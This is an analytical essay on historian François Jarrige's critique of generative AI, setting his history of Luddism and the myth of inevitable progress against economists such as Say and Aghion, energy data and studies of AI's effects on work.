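# François Jarrige on generative AI: progress, inevitability and democratic choice

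## Who François Jarrige is and the history he argues from

François Jarrige is a French historian of industrialisation who teaches at the University of Burgundy in Dijon. He became known for studying workers who broke machines in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and the many people since who have doubted that new technology amounts to progress. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has applied that history to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code after training on large amounts of data. In interviews and essays for French audiences, he argues that enthusiasm for AI revives an old belief in progress and that its promoters wrongly present its spread as inevitable. He thinks societies should decide politically which technologies to adopt.

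Jarrige's curriculum vitae (2025) lists him as a *maître de conférences*, a tenured lecturer, since September 2010. His 2007 doctoral thesis deals with machine-breaking in France, England and Belgium between 1780 and 1860. Eric Hobsbawm, the British Marxist historian who had reopened the subject in the 1950s, sat on the jury. The thesis takes its title from a workers' name for the new machines, *tueuses de bras*, "killers of arms", because they took work away from people's hands. The book that came out of it, *Au temps des « tueuses de bras »* (Jarrige, 2009), starts with cotton, moves to the woollen districts between 1800 and 1830, then turns to the urban trades and the mid-century crisis.

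Two later books bring the argument closer to the present. *Technocritiques* (2014) covers two centuries of objections to machines, up to nuclear power and biotechnology. *On arrête (parfois) le progrès* (2022), "Progress can (sometimes) be stopped", is subtitled "History and degrowth". Degrowth means a planned reduction in the material and energy use of rich economies. Jarrige takes sides in his writing. He sits on the editorial committee of the ecological review *Terrestres*, and in 2023 he contributed the entry on Luddism to a book supporting the environmental protest movement Les Soulèvements de la Terre.

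### The cloth-shearers

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines and signed their threatening letters with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Bourdeau, Jarrige and Vincent (2006), in *Le passé d'une désillusion*, date the movement to 1811 to 1817. They write that historians ignored it for generations and then disparaged it, until E. P. Thompson re-evaluated it in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). Thompson wanted to rescue "the Luddite cropper", among others, from "the enormous condescension of posterity". Outside the universities, "Luddism" is still mostly an insult for refusing a technology, though some critics of digital technology use it as praise.

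Croppers, or cloth-shearers (*tondeurs* in France), finished woollen cloth, which comes off the loom with a rough surface. They raised the nap with teasels and cut it level with hand shears about four feet long. Good work added a lot to the price of a piece of cloth and careless work could ruin it, so croppers were well paid and hard to replace. The shearing frame made them easier to replace, because someone with little training could operate it. It held the same kind of blades in a carriage that a water wheel drew across the cloth.

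Before they attacked any machines, Yorkshire's croppers petitioned Parliament to enforce old statutes, including a Tudor ban on gig mills, the machines that raised the nap. Parliament repealed those statutes in 1809. The attacks on shearing frames came in 1812, the same year Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. According to tradition, the croppers' sledgehammers came from the same smithy at Marsden that built the frames. In France, workers in Vienne, a cloth town south of Lyon, attacked a new shearing machine in 1819. Jarrige has written about that rising, and in 2012 he published a comparison of Europe's shearers between 1750 and 1850, with the phrase "sociotechnical negotiations" in its subtitle.

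"Negotiations" is an unusual word for riots, but it is central to Jarrige's interpretation of them. Hobsbawm had described machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot", a way for people without legal unions to put pressure on an employer, and Jarrige cites the article in the notes to the paperback edition of his survey, *Technocritiques* (2016). On this view, skilled workers opposed particular machines in particular circumstances. French knitters who destroyed circular frames during the mid-century crisis kept repeating that they would touch no other property, and onlookers in the street applauded. A reviewer of the thesis book for the online journal La Vie des idées (2010) drew attention to the other half of its argument, that the same working world that broke machines also invented and improved them.

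Jarrige draws on such cases to develop the wider notion of technocritique, his name for the long tradition of questioning particular technologies and the claim that they are progress. A review of *Technocritiques* in the left-wing journal Contretemps quotes him as saying that "the dividing line does not run between supporters and opponents of technology". He sees the dispute as one between people who treat techniques as neutral tools and technical progress as unquestionable dogma, and people who see power and domination in techniques. The reviewer adds that Jarrige plainly belongs to the second group.

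The tradition of resistance that Jarrige describes can become too broad. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a French internet engineer, liked Jarrige's short history of resistance to technology, which goes back to antiquity and to medieval peasants who refused large mills because the mills extended the power of lords and merchants. But Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Face au monstre mécanique*, objected to the inclusion of Theodore Kaczynski, the American who killed people with letter bombs. The objection is fair, because including a man who violently opposed industrial society as a whole does not support the argument that shearers had specific and intelligible grievances.

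### The economists' reply

Even if the shearers were rational, it does not follow that stopping the machine would have been good for anyone else. Economists made this point at the time, in a debate that Jarrige describes in *Machines et socialismes à l'ère industrielle* as involving workers, manufacturers, artists, philosophers, liberal economists and socialists. The best-known reply to the machine-breakers is the compensation argument. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued in his *Traité d'économie politique* of 1803 that machines destroy some jobs but create others, because they lower prices and so produce new demand. His favourite example was the printing press, which ruined the copyists but soon led the book trade to employ far more people than copying ever had.

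In an invented example, ten shearers in one town finish ten pieces of cloth a day and earn 3 francs each, so shearing costs 30 francs a day. A new machine then lets two of them do the same work. Their wages come to 6 francs and the machine costs 9 francs a day to buy and maintain, so shearing now costs 15 francs a day. The other eight shearers lose their jobs. Competition forces the clothier to lower the price of cloth by the amount saved, which leaves buyers with 15 francs a day to spend on other things, such as shoes and furniture.

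| Where the 30 francs go | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Shearers | 30 francs, ten jobs | 6 francs, two jobs |
| Machine-builders and menders | none | 9 francs, three jobs |
| Shoemakers and joiners | none | 15 francs, five jobs |

There are still ten jobs at 3 francs, and the buyers now have shoes and furniture as well as cloth. If the clothier keeps the saving instead of lowering his price, the result is much the same, as long as he spends or invests it. Fear of machines then looks like an error in arithmetic, because the shearer sees the eight jobs that vanish in front of him but not the eight that appear elsewhere.

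The arithmetic holds only if every franc becomes somebody's wages, and part of the 9 francs will go to iron and interest. Even if it holds, it doesn't account for time. The shearers lose their pay the day the machine starts, but the shoemaker hires only when he has enough orders, which may be next year. The machine-builders may work in another town or another country. And a shoemaker who needs help will probably hire a boy of fifteen over a shearer of forty-five whose one valuable skill has just lost its market value. If the new trades also pay 1.50 francs instead of 3, the 24 francs that no longer go to shearers would support sixteen jobs instead of eight. An economist counting jobs would record a success, but a former shearer who found one of them would earn half his old income.

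Say knew about the delay and allowed that a new machine could do real harm at first. He suggested that the authorities might confine it to districts short of labour, or employ displaced workers on roads and canals. These proposals were closer to what the croppers had asked of Parliament than later uses of his argument suggest. David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the day, went further in 1821, when he added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles* and withdrew his earlier confidence in it. He argued that an employer who moves money from wages into machines can reduce the demand for labour, and that workers as a class may lose by it, at least for a time.

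The compensation argument and the shearers' complaint can both be true, because Say's claim is about the number of jobs in an economy once it has adjusted, while the complaint is about what happens to certain people in one place in the meantime. Bortzmeyer thinks the machines did sharply worsen the rebels' lives in nearly every such revolt, though he says this is his own opinion and that Jarrige's book has a different purpose. Nothing in Jarrige's history refutes Say over the long run, and two centuries of rising employment support him. But the history does undermine the habit of citing the long run to call the objectors stupid. It also leaves open the political question of who should bear the hardship of the adjustment and whether they have a voice in it, which arithmetic cannot settle.

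### "You can't stop progress"

People usually close that question by saying that nobody has a choice. The French stock phrase for this is *on n'arrête pas le progrès*, "you can't stop progress", which people also use as a joke about useless gadgets. In 2021 Jarrige wrote an article about the phrase for the first issue of *Brasero*, a review of "counter-history". In the subtitle, he called it a modern myth and placed its invention before 1914.

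The claim fits the chronology of his other work. In *Technocritiques* he describes the years from 1800 to 1850 as "the invention of industrialism", when criticism of machines was widespread and technical progress was still far from an article of faith. Another reviewer in Contretemps, writing on his early books, says that suspicion of machines lasted until the middle of the century, and asks whether the saying had always seemed so obvious. Mabi (2016), in *Comment arrêter le progrès*, writes that the early critics in Jarrige's account were defending a way of life, and that talk of inevitable progress settled in only from the mid-nineteenth century. By then workers found it increasingly hard to refuse machines outright, and after 1848 they tried to soften and regulate the effects.

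Changes in language and public ceremony helped prepare people to see technical progress as unavoidable. In *Qu'est-ce que l'industrie ?*, Jarrige recalls that *industrie* once meant skill or diligence, and only slowly came to mean mass production in large factories, as political economists made the new order respectable. Jarrige (2008), in *Les inventeurs, héros déchus du progrès technique*, reviewed Christine MacLeod's history of how nineteenth-century Britain turned engineers such as James Watt and George Stephenson into national heroes. By 1908, when a strike at Hazebrouck in northern France raised the question of machines again, people were being advised to accept this progress. Jarrige's article on the strike is titled "let the progress that cannot be avoided take its course".

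Jarrige shows that the saying is recent, but a recent belief can still be true, as the germ theory of disease is. The spread of the shearing frame is more direct evidence against inevitability, because it took soldiers and the gallows to help establish the machine in Yorkshire. Bortzmeyer draws the same lesson from the book he reviewed. He concludes that progress does not happen by itself, and that people with interests decided on each use of a technique and could have decided otherwise.

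Jarrige also gives counterexamples in the conclusion of *Technocritiques*, where he writes that societies often "disinvent" techniques, abandoning and forgetting machines they had celebrated as revolutionary. He names supersonic airliners, asbestos, the insecticide DDT and the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer. These cases disprove the saying if it is taken literally. But societies gave up most of these techniques after decades of use, once the damage was clear and substitutes were available, and the airliners also lost money. The examples are weaker evidence that a society can reject a profitable, general-purpose technology at the start.

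### Robots, 5G and the Amish

Jarrige was writing about digital technology long before ChatGPT. In 2015 he co-wrote an opinion piece on universities "under digital hypnosis". In 2019 he co-edited a volume of criticism of digital schooling, and a note on the "dead end" of smart cities followed in January 2020. The piece closest to his later remarks on AI is "Promesses robotiques et liquidation du politique" (Robotic promises and the liquidation of politics), which appeared in the monthly *Esprit* in spring 2017. Its title already links two themes he returned to after 2022, technological promises and the disappearance of political choice.

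The argument reached a wider public on 14 September 2020, when President Emmanuel Macron answered opponents of 5G mobile networks who were asking for a pause. He said that France was the country of the Enlightenment and of innovation, that many people wanted to meet today's problems by "going back to the oil lamp", and that he did not believe "the Amish model" would solve ecological ones. The Grenoble activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre published a letter that quotes him. The Amish are a branch of the Mennonites with roots in sixteenth-century Anabaptism. According to the religion observatory ORELA, their image as people from another age comes largely from novels and films such as *Witness*.

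The remark gave Jarrige, a historian of machine-breaking, a useful example. President Macron had answered a question about one network by describing people who refuse everything, much as nineteenth-century commentators had responded to the shearers. Ten days later, Jarrige published an article in the online daily *AOC* whose title describes Macron as "trapped by technosolutionism". The word means the habit of treating social or ecological problems as ones that new technology will solve; Ifri (2025), the French institute of international relations, uses it for technological "solutions" to questions that are by nature complex and many-sided. On 28 September, the news site *Mediapart* published an interview with him framed by the question of whether the Amish model was better than the start-up model.

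Jarrige's objections to AI predate ChatGPT. By 2021 he had begun to connect the history of technology criticism to AI, in a chapter called "A genealogy of technocritics" for *AI and Law. A Critical Overview*, a collection that Karim Benyekhlef edited in Montreal. A sceptic could reply that Jarrige has said similar things about looms, robots, smart cities and 5G, so he may be applying the same argument to each new technology and has to show each time that it fits.

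## The interviews: AI as a new version of the promise of progress

Jarrige's fullest attempt in an interview to apply his history to AI is a filmed conversation of about an hour and a half with Antithèse, a French-language interview channel. Video Highlight's *La TECHNOLOGIE*, an automatic English summary of the film, reprints the channel's list of chapters. Jarrige spends over twenty-three minutes on the history of progress and thirteen on the Luddites. He has made most of his argument by the time he turns to AI, which he discusses for less than six minutes (1:11:14 to 1:16:59) before moving on to degrowth.

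The summary is fairly reliable on the order of Jarrige's points but not on his wording. It misspells his name in two ways and apparently gives the name of the degrowth economist Timothée Parrique as "Timothé Paris". The channel's description gives no date, but remarks about Elon Musk's reactionary turn and about machines taking over mental work suggest that the conversation took place after ChatGPT appeared.

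AI is a small part of what Jarrige discusses with journalists. His own list of media appearances, which runs to May 2025, includes interviews with *Alternatives économiques* on degrowth, the Swiss broadcaster RTS on animal power, and France Inter and France Culture on fossil capitalism and the place of nature in history. On 4 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, he spoke to Olivier Berruyer of the site Elucid about destruction in the name of "progress". Later that year, the review *Philitt* headlined an interview with his remark that technocritique challenges "the simplistic view of technique as linear progress". None of the titles from these years mentions AI, and the list includes no interview with *Le Monde*, *Mediapart* or *Reporterre* after ChatGPT's release.

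### How progress came to mean machines

In the Antithèse interview, Jarrige treats progress as an idea that people invented at a certain time. He uses "regimes of historicity", the historian François Hartog's term for the ways a society connects its past, present and future. Some societies have thought of time as a cycle, while others have thought of it as a line that leads upwards. The word "progress" was once neutral and meant only an advance, so people could speak of the progress of a fire or a disease.

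By the late eighteenth century, progress meant change for the better, above all freedom from the old order, and the French Revolution made it plausible that people could remake their own future. The mathematician and revolutionary Condorcet wrote the classic statement of this idea while hiding from the Jacobins. He hoped for an end to inequality between nations, more equality within each nation, and the improvement of human beings, with machines as a possible means to these goals.

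Jarrige argues that industrial technique displaced these other meanings during the nineteenth century. A new machine then counted as progress because it was new, and anyone who objected to it seemed to be objecting to human improvement. He thinks AI's promoters have inherited this myth of progress.

Jarrige counters with the utopian socialist Charles Fourier, who complained in the 1830s that the word "progress" means little until the speaker explains what kind he means. A comfortable household may want lower taxes, and a poor one better public services. Jarrige also gives the example of telephone boxes. From the 1970s the French state spent heavily on them, until each of the country's 35,000 or so communes had at least one. They took about thirty years to install and, once most people had mobile phones, about five to remove. Most people would call the mobile phone progress, but removing the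 boxes left anyone who could not afford one without a public telephone. Jarrige asks whether shared or personal devices are better for access and for the environment, a question nobody had to answer before the boxes were removed.

His account is least convincing where technology and welfare improved together. Life expectancy at birth in France rose from about 45 years in 1900 to above 80 today, and much of that increase came from vaccines, antibiotics and clean water. People therefore had reasons beyond ideology to associate progress with technology. A defender of Jarrige could reply that the gains also depended on political decisions, since governments had to build the sewers and organise the vaccination. That is true, but it implies that some techniques deserve to be called progress, and an opponent of AI then has to explain why a particular use of it does not.

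### The promise of a weightless economy

Jarrige thinks that belief in progress has collapsed and recovered more than once. Two world wars damaged it, and after 1945 hopes for peace and for the new international institutions restored it. In the 1970s the oil crisis and the first widely heard ecological warnings damaged it again. Around 1990 the collapse of the Soviet Union and the spread of computers revived it, though politicians and companies now spoke less of progress and more of "innovation", the "knowledge society" and an "immaterial" economy. In Lisbon in March 2000, the European Union's leaders set the EU the goal of becoming "the most competitive and dynamic knowledge-based economy in the world".

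The new vocabulary carried a promise that if wealth came from information instead of steel, growth would no longer run into material limits. In 1987 a United Nations commission led by the Norwegian prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, had popularized the phrase "sustainable development," which Jarrige takes to mean that innovation would let economies grow while doing less damage to nature. He objects that carbon emissions and the extraction of raw materials have increased ever since.

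Both the chronology and the objection need some qualification. In the 1970s the French state launched a huge nuclear programme as well as installing the telephone boxes, so the public was losing faith in progress much more than engineers and ministers were. And although global emissions have risen, French and British emissions have fallen since 1990 while both economies grew. Jarrige points out that Europe moved much of its dirty extraction abroad, and counting imported goods makes the fall smaller but does not eliminate it. Still, the world uses more energy and materials than it did before the digital economy, and people in the 1990s had good reason to expect otherwise.

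Jarrige presents AI as the next promise in this series. He has long studied such promises, in a 2006 article on the railway as a technological utopia and a 2022 chapter on hydrogen and the "genealogy of energy promises". Even inventions with little in common can be compared in this way, because their promoters always ask for money and patience now in return for benefits later.

But an argument from past promises depends on which promises one counts. In the 1830s French admirers of the railway, such as the engineer Michel Chevalier, expected it to shrink distances and bring peace between peoples. It did shrink distances, but it did not bring peace, and in 1914 it carried armies to the front. Jarrige's history gives much better grounds for doubting promises about what a technology will do for humanity than promises about what it will be able to do, and his remarks on AI do not distinguish between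 the two.

### An old technology and its unseen workers

Jarrige says that AI dates from the 1950s, though companies market it as a revolution. The date is right. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and in 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented a simple artificial neural network that learned from examples. Today's language models also depend on the transformer, a network design from 2017, and on quantities of data and computing power that nobody had in the 1950s. But an early start is weak evidence about the size of a later change. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, but steam didn't transform most industries until the following century.

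Some people inside the field share his dislike of the marketing. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) is an interview for the newspaper *Libération* with one of the pioneers of machine learning. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley who now works in Paris, published a 2019 article titled "Artificial Intelligence. The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet". He complains that when "AI" no longer impressed people enough, its promoters moved on to "artificial general intelligence" and then to "superintelligence". Jarrige describes a similar change of labels when "innovation" replaced "progress". But Jordan is not a technocritic, and he wants engineers to build AI with markets and social needs in view. He objects to the grand talk partly because he thinks it harms technological development.

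Jarrige also says that AI rests on unacknowledged human labour, and he compares the people who feed these systems to a new proletariat. The comparison covers both the workers whom companies pay, often badly, to label images and grade a model's answers, and everyone whose writing and photographs developers collected from the internet. The sociologist Antonio Casilli made the paid "click work" well known in France with *En attendant les robots* (2019). "Proletariat" suits the click workers, who sell their labour for a wage and can demand a better one, but it hardly suits somebody whose old forum posts went into a training set. That person has sold nothing, and their complaint is closer to that of an author whose book someone has copied. Both groups nonetheless did real work. *Le travail au temps de l'IA* (Jarrige, 2025) deals instead with how AI affects the jobs of those who have to work with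 it.

### Energy: cheaper answers, larger totals

According to Video Highlight, Jarrige argues that AI's demand for electricity contradicts the earlier promise that digital technology would reduce consumption. He first says that electricity lets people use energy far from where it is produced, so they stop seeing the coal, dam or reactor that supplies it. A chatbot hides its energy supply in the same way, since the user sees only a box of text.

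The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures (*AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge*, Enlit World, April 2026). In November the agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, which means growth of nearly 16 per cent a year (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase.

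Companies can truthfully answer that each task takes less energy than it used to, but total use also depends on the number of tasks. Suppose a system answers a million questions a day at one unit of energy each, for a total of one million units. If engineers make it ten times as efficient and people then ask twenty million questions a day, the total rises to two million units. Efficiency reduces total use only when demand grows more slowly than efficiency, and cheaper answers encourage people to ask more. The English economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument about coal in 1865, when better steam engines were helping to increase Britain's coal use.

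Jarrige is right that data centres' electricity consumption is rising, but the figures do not prove everything he wants them to. They cover all data centres, including those that stream films and keep bank records, and even so the total for 2025 was less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity. The figure for 2030 is a projection, and slow grid connections and equipment shortages may hold it down. The figures also leave out any energy that AI might save elsewhere, for instance by running a heating system or a freight network better. Showing that AI makes the whole economy heavier would require weighing those savings against the extra consumption. But the burden of proof now falls on anyone who still promises a lighter economy, who has to show savings large enough to offset a doubling in five years.

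### Probabilistic machines and a proof

Jarrige's other testable claim is that today's AI works with probabilities and is not truly intelligent. This wording comes from a software-generated summary that condenses a few minutes of talk into a sentence or two, so he may well have qualified the claim more carefully. The first half correctly describes language models. A model breaks text into small pieces, calculates how likely each possible piece is to come next, selects one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers also train the model further by rewarding answers that people or automatic tests judge to be good.

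The second half does not follow from the first, as the mathematics of 2026 makes clear. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed what became known as the Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns puzzles in which each town on a map must have one of many colours, and each road has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If all the rules can hold together, a solution is easy to find. You colour one town, follow the roads, and start again with another colour if two rules clash. But Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, telling a map where nearly all, but not all, of the rules can hold together from one where hardly any can is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

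On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture by an AI system, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. A system that produces text by probability solved a problem that specialists had failed to solve for over two decades. Choosing each step by probability does not limit where the steps can lead, and once Lean has checked the proof, how it was found does not affect whether it is correct.

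Mathematics is a favourable case because a program can check a proof and reject a false one. No comparable program can verify a summary of a medical file or an account of a strike in 1908, so a fluent, plausible error may go unnoticed. The word "probabilistic" is a useful warning in such cases, but it is out of date as a general verdict on what AI can do.

"Truly intelligent" could also mean conscious, or able to understand as a person does. The philosopher Alombert (2025), in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, objects to the name "artificial intelligence" on such grounds. She sees it as part of a habit of speaking about digital products as if they had minds, like "smart" phones and "learning" machines. A proof of Khot's conjecture does not refute her, since it does not show what, if anything, the system understands. But her objection does not support a charge of hype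 either, because a machine without a mind may still do everything its makers advertise. Alombert herself asks whether people could produce AI collectively and escape the hold of opaque private companies, which would have little point if AI did nothing useful.

Jarrige's argument does not depend on the claim that AI is unintelligent. His questions about who gains from a machine and what it uses up would be just as good if AI were intelligent. The claim also fits badly with the rest of the interview. Just before he turns to AI, he says that automation now threatens mental tasks that people used to think were safe. A system can threaten those tasks only if it does them well enough for an employer. The shearers in his history feared the machines because the machines worked.

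However, real capabilities change the answers. If AI had been a fraud, a society that refused it would have lost nothing. A system that can solve problems of this difficulty might also help find a medicine, and refusing it could then lead to deaths. Jarrige can still say that companies exaggerate the social benefits and leave out the drawbacks, and the energy figures partly support him, but he can no longer presume that the technical promises are inflated just because earlier ones were.

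The same capabilities make it harder to ignore the fear that AI might escape human control. Neither superintelligence nor human extinction appears in the summary of the Antithèse interview or in the titles on Jarrige's list. Jordan does discuss them. In late September, shortly before OpenAI released its proof, he told Cerf that superintelligence was "a science-fiction term" and that letting such talk dominate public debate was very harmful. He described the young people who resign from AI companies with warnings as naive and aware of the attention they will attract. That may be true of some, but their motives for warning do not determine whether the danger exists. Jarrige has written at length about industrial pollution, and in the Antithèse interview he recalls that people once celebrated asbestos. A historian with those examples in mind has less reason than Jordan to dismiss a warning because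 it sounds far-fetched.

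## The 2025 essay: AI at work and the belief that it is inevitable

Jarrige's main written statement on AI is "Le travail au temps de l'IA" (Work in the age of AI), his review of a book by the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell. La Vie des idées published it on 6 November 2025, about three years after ChatGPT's release. In the intervening years he published on draught animals, sheep farming, concrete and France's environmental police.

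Jarrige defines AI more carefully in the essay than in the Antithèse interview. He borrows the education ministry's wording, which covers digital services that use probabilistic algorithms and can produce results comparable to those of human thought. This lets him set aside whether the machine is intelligent and ask what employers do with it. Most of his answer comes from Carbonell's book, and he agrees with it so warmly that a reader can easily confuse the two men's claims.

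### From translator to corrector

Carbonell wrote his 2018 doctoral thesis on car workers at the Peugeot plant in Mulhouse. In *Un taylorisme augmenté* (2025) he turns to translators, journalists and cancer doctors. The title refers to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who in 1911 told managers to study how skilled workers did a job, divide it into small operations and give each worker exact instructions. Carbonell relies mainly on Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who argued in 1974 that this method takes the planning of work away from the people who carry it out. An employer who splits up a job no longer depends on workers who know all of it, and can pay less for the simple parts.

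Carbonell's thesis of augmented Taylorism is that firms now use AI to extend Taylorism to professions that had largely escaped it. Jarrige quotes him calling AI "a tool for degrading work in the hands of companies". Carbonell rejects the more familiar views that new technology raises the level of skill jobs require, or that it polarises employment by adding expert jobs at the top and badly paid ones at the bottom while the middle shrinks.

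Translation is the clearest case. An agency runs a text through a machine and sends the translator the result to correct, at a lower rate per word because a draft already exists. The draft sets the structure and tone of each sentence, and the translator has to find the mistakes, which is tiring because they are easy to miss in fluent prose. Jarrige reports Carbonell's conclusion that a creative activity becomes increasingly tedious, a process Carbonell calls "machinic dispossession".

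A hypothetical translator who earns 10 cents a word and translates 2,500 words a day makes €250. If the agency pays her 4 cents a word to correct machine output instead, she has to correct 6,250 words a day to earn the same. That is possible, since some translators manage 6,000 to 8,000. But two people can then do the work of five, so three will need other work unless clients order two and a half times as many words. Carbonell presents the degradation of work as an alternative to the story of vanishing jobs, but in this example the lower rate and the lost jobs have the same cause.

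He finds a similar "loss of control over the creative act" among journalists, who may end up checking an article that software has drafted. Jarrige mentions oncologists without describing their case. They matter to the argument because they are highly qualified, and Carbonell holds that AI can simplify, standardise or split up a job at any level of qualification. A hospital could have software rank the possible treatments and leave the doctor to approve the first. But an oncologist can overrule the ranking, because she is legally responsible for the patient and her profession controls who may practise. A freelance translator, by contrast, will probably lose the client if she refuses the new rate.

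This difference suggests that bargaining power matters at least as much as the software. The American historian David Noble, whose work Jarrige cites in support of Carbonell, reached a similar conclusion about machine tools. After 1945, engineers could automate a lathe by recording a skilled machinist's movements and playing them back, or by having programmers write the instructions in an office. Manufacturers mostly chose the second method, which Noble argued was because managers wanted control of the shop floor as well as lower costs. His history supports Carbonell's claim that tools are not neutral, but it also shows that automation could have left more of the skill with the machinists. It therefore does not follow that AI must degrade work wherever employers introduce it.

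### Jarrige's own charge of fatalism

Jarrige makes a broader claim than Carbonell's. He writes that "a real fatalism" is taking hold in large companies, state education and public administration, and that it permits no objection or doubt. Technological fatalism is the belief that a technology will spread whatever people decide, and that they can only adapt. Jarrige gives no survey or case to show how common it is, and his claim is too strong if he means it literally, because his own essay mentions campaigns to refuse AI. A month later, French academics published a manifesto of "conscientious objection", which three signatories discussed on the radio programme behind the University of Montpellier's *IAg*. It is more plausible that people may object but the managers who buy the software seldom treat refusal as an option.

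*Interdire l'IA à l'université n'est pas une politique, c'est un aveu d'impuissance* (Henriot, 2026), published in *Le Monde*, is an example of the kind of talk Jarrige has in mind. Christian Henriot, also a historian, argues that banning AI at universities would be an admission of powerlessness, and that they should stop defending "a building in ruins" and take on the change already under way. Someone can accept that students already use AI without believing that this was inevitable, and a rule that no teacher can enforce may well be a bad rule. The argument becomes fatalistic when people infer from students' current use of AI that no university could sensibly choose otherwise, for instance by returning to handwritten examinations.

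At the end of the essay, Jarrige politely regrets two omissions in the book. Carbonell did not investigate how people resist AI in offices, factories, schools and trade unions, and he did not look closely enough at the "prophets" who try to install it in organisations. The first omission is serious. In his own work on the shearers, Jarrige treats the introduction of machines as a negotiation whose outcome depended on the strength of each side. If that is also true of AI, a sociologist who describes what firms want from the technology has covered only one side of the negotiation, and may wrongly assume that employers get what they planned.

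### Aghion's case for adoption

Jarrige names the economist Philippe Aghion as a promoter of AI. Aghion, a professor at the Collège de France, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on innovation and growth. Jarrige says that such economists constantly legitimise AI in the name of an old imagery of progress and international competitiveness, and that they want to remove every restraint on it and leave aside the environmental and political questions.

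Much of the first accusation is fair. Aghion and Anne Bouverot chaired the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, whose report *AI* (2024) opens by calling AI "an unavoidable technological revolution". Aghion's *Job maker or job taker?* (2025) opens with the same phrase. CASD, a French research-data service, says in its notice *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »* that the government had asked the commission to help put France "at the forefront of the AI revolution". The commissioners do propose permanent public debates, but as a way to "create the conditions for collective adoption", so citizens would discuss how to use AI after the government had already decided whether to use it.

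Aghion does, however, think that policy can affect who benefits. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission says that a technology's existence does not guarantee gains and that France's lag "is not inevitable", and it asks for €5 billion of public money a year for five years. Aghion can think AI unavoidable and still call for this effort because he expects other countries to go ahead anyway. "If you adopt AI, you are more productive and therefore more competitive," he told France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council, in a hearing summarised in CESE's *Philippe Aghion, professeur au Collège de France* (2024). A firm that refuses a useful machine may lose its customers to one that accepts it. Jarrige does not answer this argument in his essay, and it would hold even if nobody believed the myth of progress.

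Jarrige is wrong that Aghion wants to remove every brake. Aghion would loosen some rules on data, including French rules on health data, and he opposes a tax on robots. But he also wants stricter merger control to stop a few large firms from dominating AI, and a Danish-style system in which the state supports and retrains people who lose their jobs. He does not want schools to give pupils AI before they have learned to write and reason. The commissioners warn that AI could face mass rejection unless it gives "more power to citizens and workers", and they make negotiation between employers and staff the "cornerstone" of its use. They answer these political questions within a plan for faster adoption.

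The complaint about the environment is more accurate. The chapter on whether AI threatens the planet takes up about two of the more than 120 pages in the commission's report. Aghion's article mentions the environment once, in a list of things that AI will affect, and none of its five recommendations concerns energy. *Révolutions technologiques du début jusqu'à l'IA* (Aghion, 2024), a course given at the Collège de France, begins with two fears about technological revolutions, faster automation and the replacement of human labour. That opening list includes neither pollution nor the quality of work.

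### What happens to the people who use it

Aghion and Carbonell agree on more than Jarrige's essay suggests. When Berthier (2024) asked whether AI would take people's jobs, in *Les IA déplacent le travail mais ne remplacent pas des emplois*, Carbonell answered that new technologies would not destroy jobs on a massive scale. Aghion and his fellow commissioners do not expect mass unemployment either. Aghion and Carbonell disagree about what the remaining jobs will be like. SKEMA Publika's *IA et travail* (2026), written by business-school researchers, sides with Aghion and predicts that work with AI will draw fully on people's cognitive, adaptive and emotional qualities.

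Aghion's best evidence is a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which covered 5,179 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines. Their employer introduced a tool that suggested replies in written chats with customers. Only some agents had it at first, so the economists could compare the two groups. Agents with the tool resolved about 14 per cent more problems an hour, and the gain was 35 per cent among the less skilled. Their customers were also less likely to ask for a supervisor. Aghion explains that the tool imitates the best performers, so beginners catch up faster.

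Carbonell could accept all of these figures and still object, because Taylor also wanted managers to collect what the best workers knew and turn it into instructions for everyone else. When a company does this with software, an experienced agent has less bargaining power because the company already owns a copy of her best answers. However, Brynjolfsson's team also found signs that agents learned from the tool and kept some of the improvement during outages. If the tool had turned them into mere checkers, they should have performed no better during outages than before it was introduced. The study was not designed to measure the effect on wages, so it does not establish whether agents shared in the gains.

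There is some evidence that experienced professionals lose skill after they start using AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before AI was introduced, doctors at these centres found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they carried out without AI. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so something else may have caused the fall. But it is large enough to take seriously, and these doctors are as qualified as Carbonell's oncologists.

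The evidence on translators counts against both Carbonell and Aghion. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Where the use of Google Translate rose by one percentage point more, employment of translators grew by about 0.7 points less. They estimate that without this rise the country would have gained some 28,000 more translation jobs. Most of the period predates ChatGPT, and the study measures the number of jobs, not their quality. Still, machine translation seems to have removed work as well as degrading it in Carbonell's main example. Aghion hoped that cheaper services would create enough new demand, but that did not happen within the occupation.

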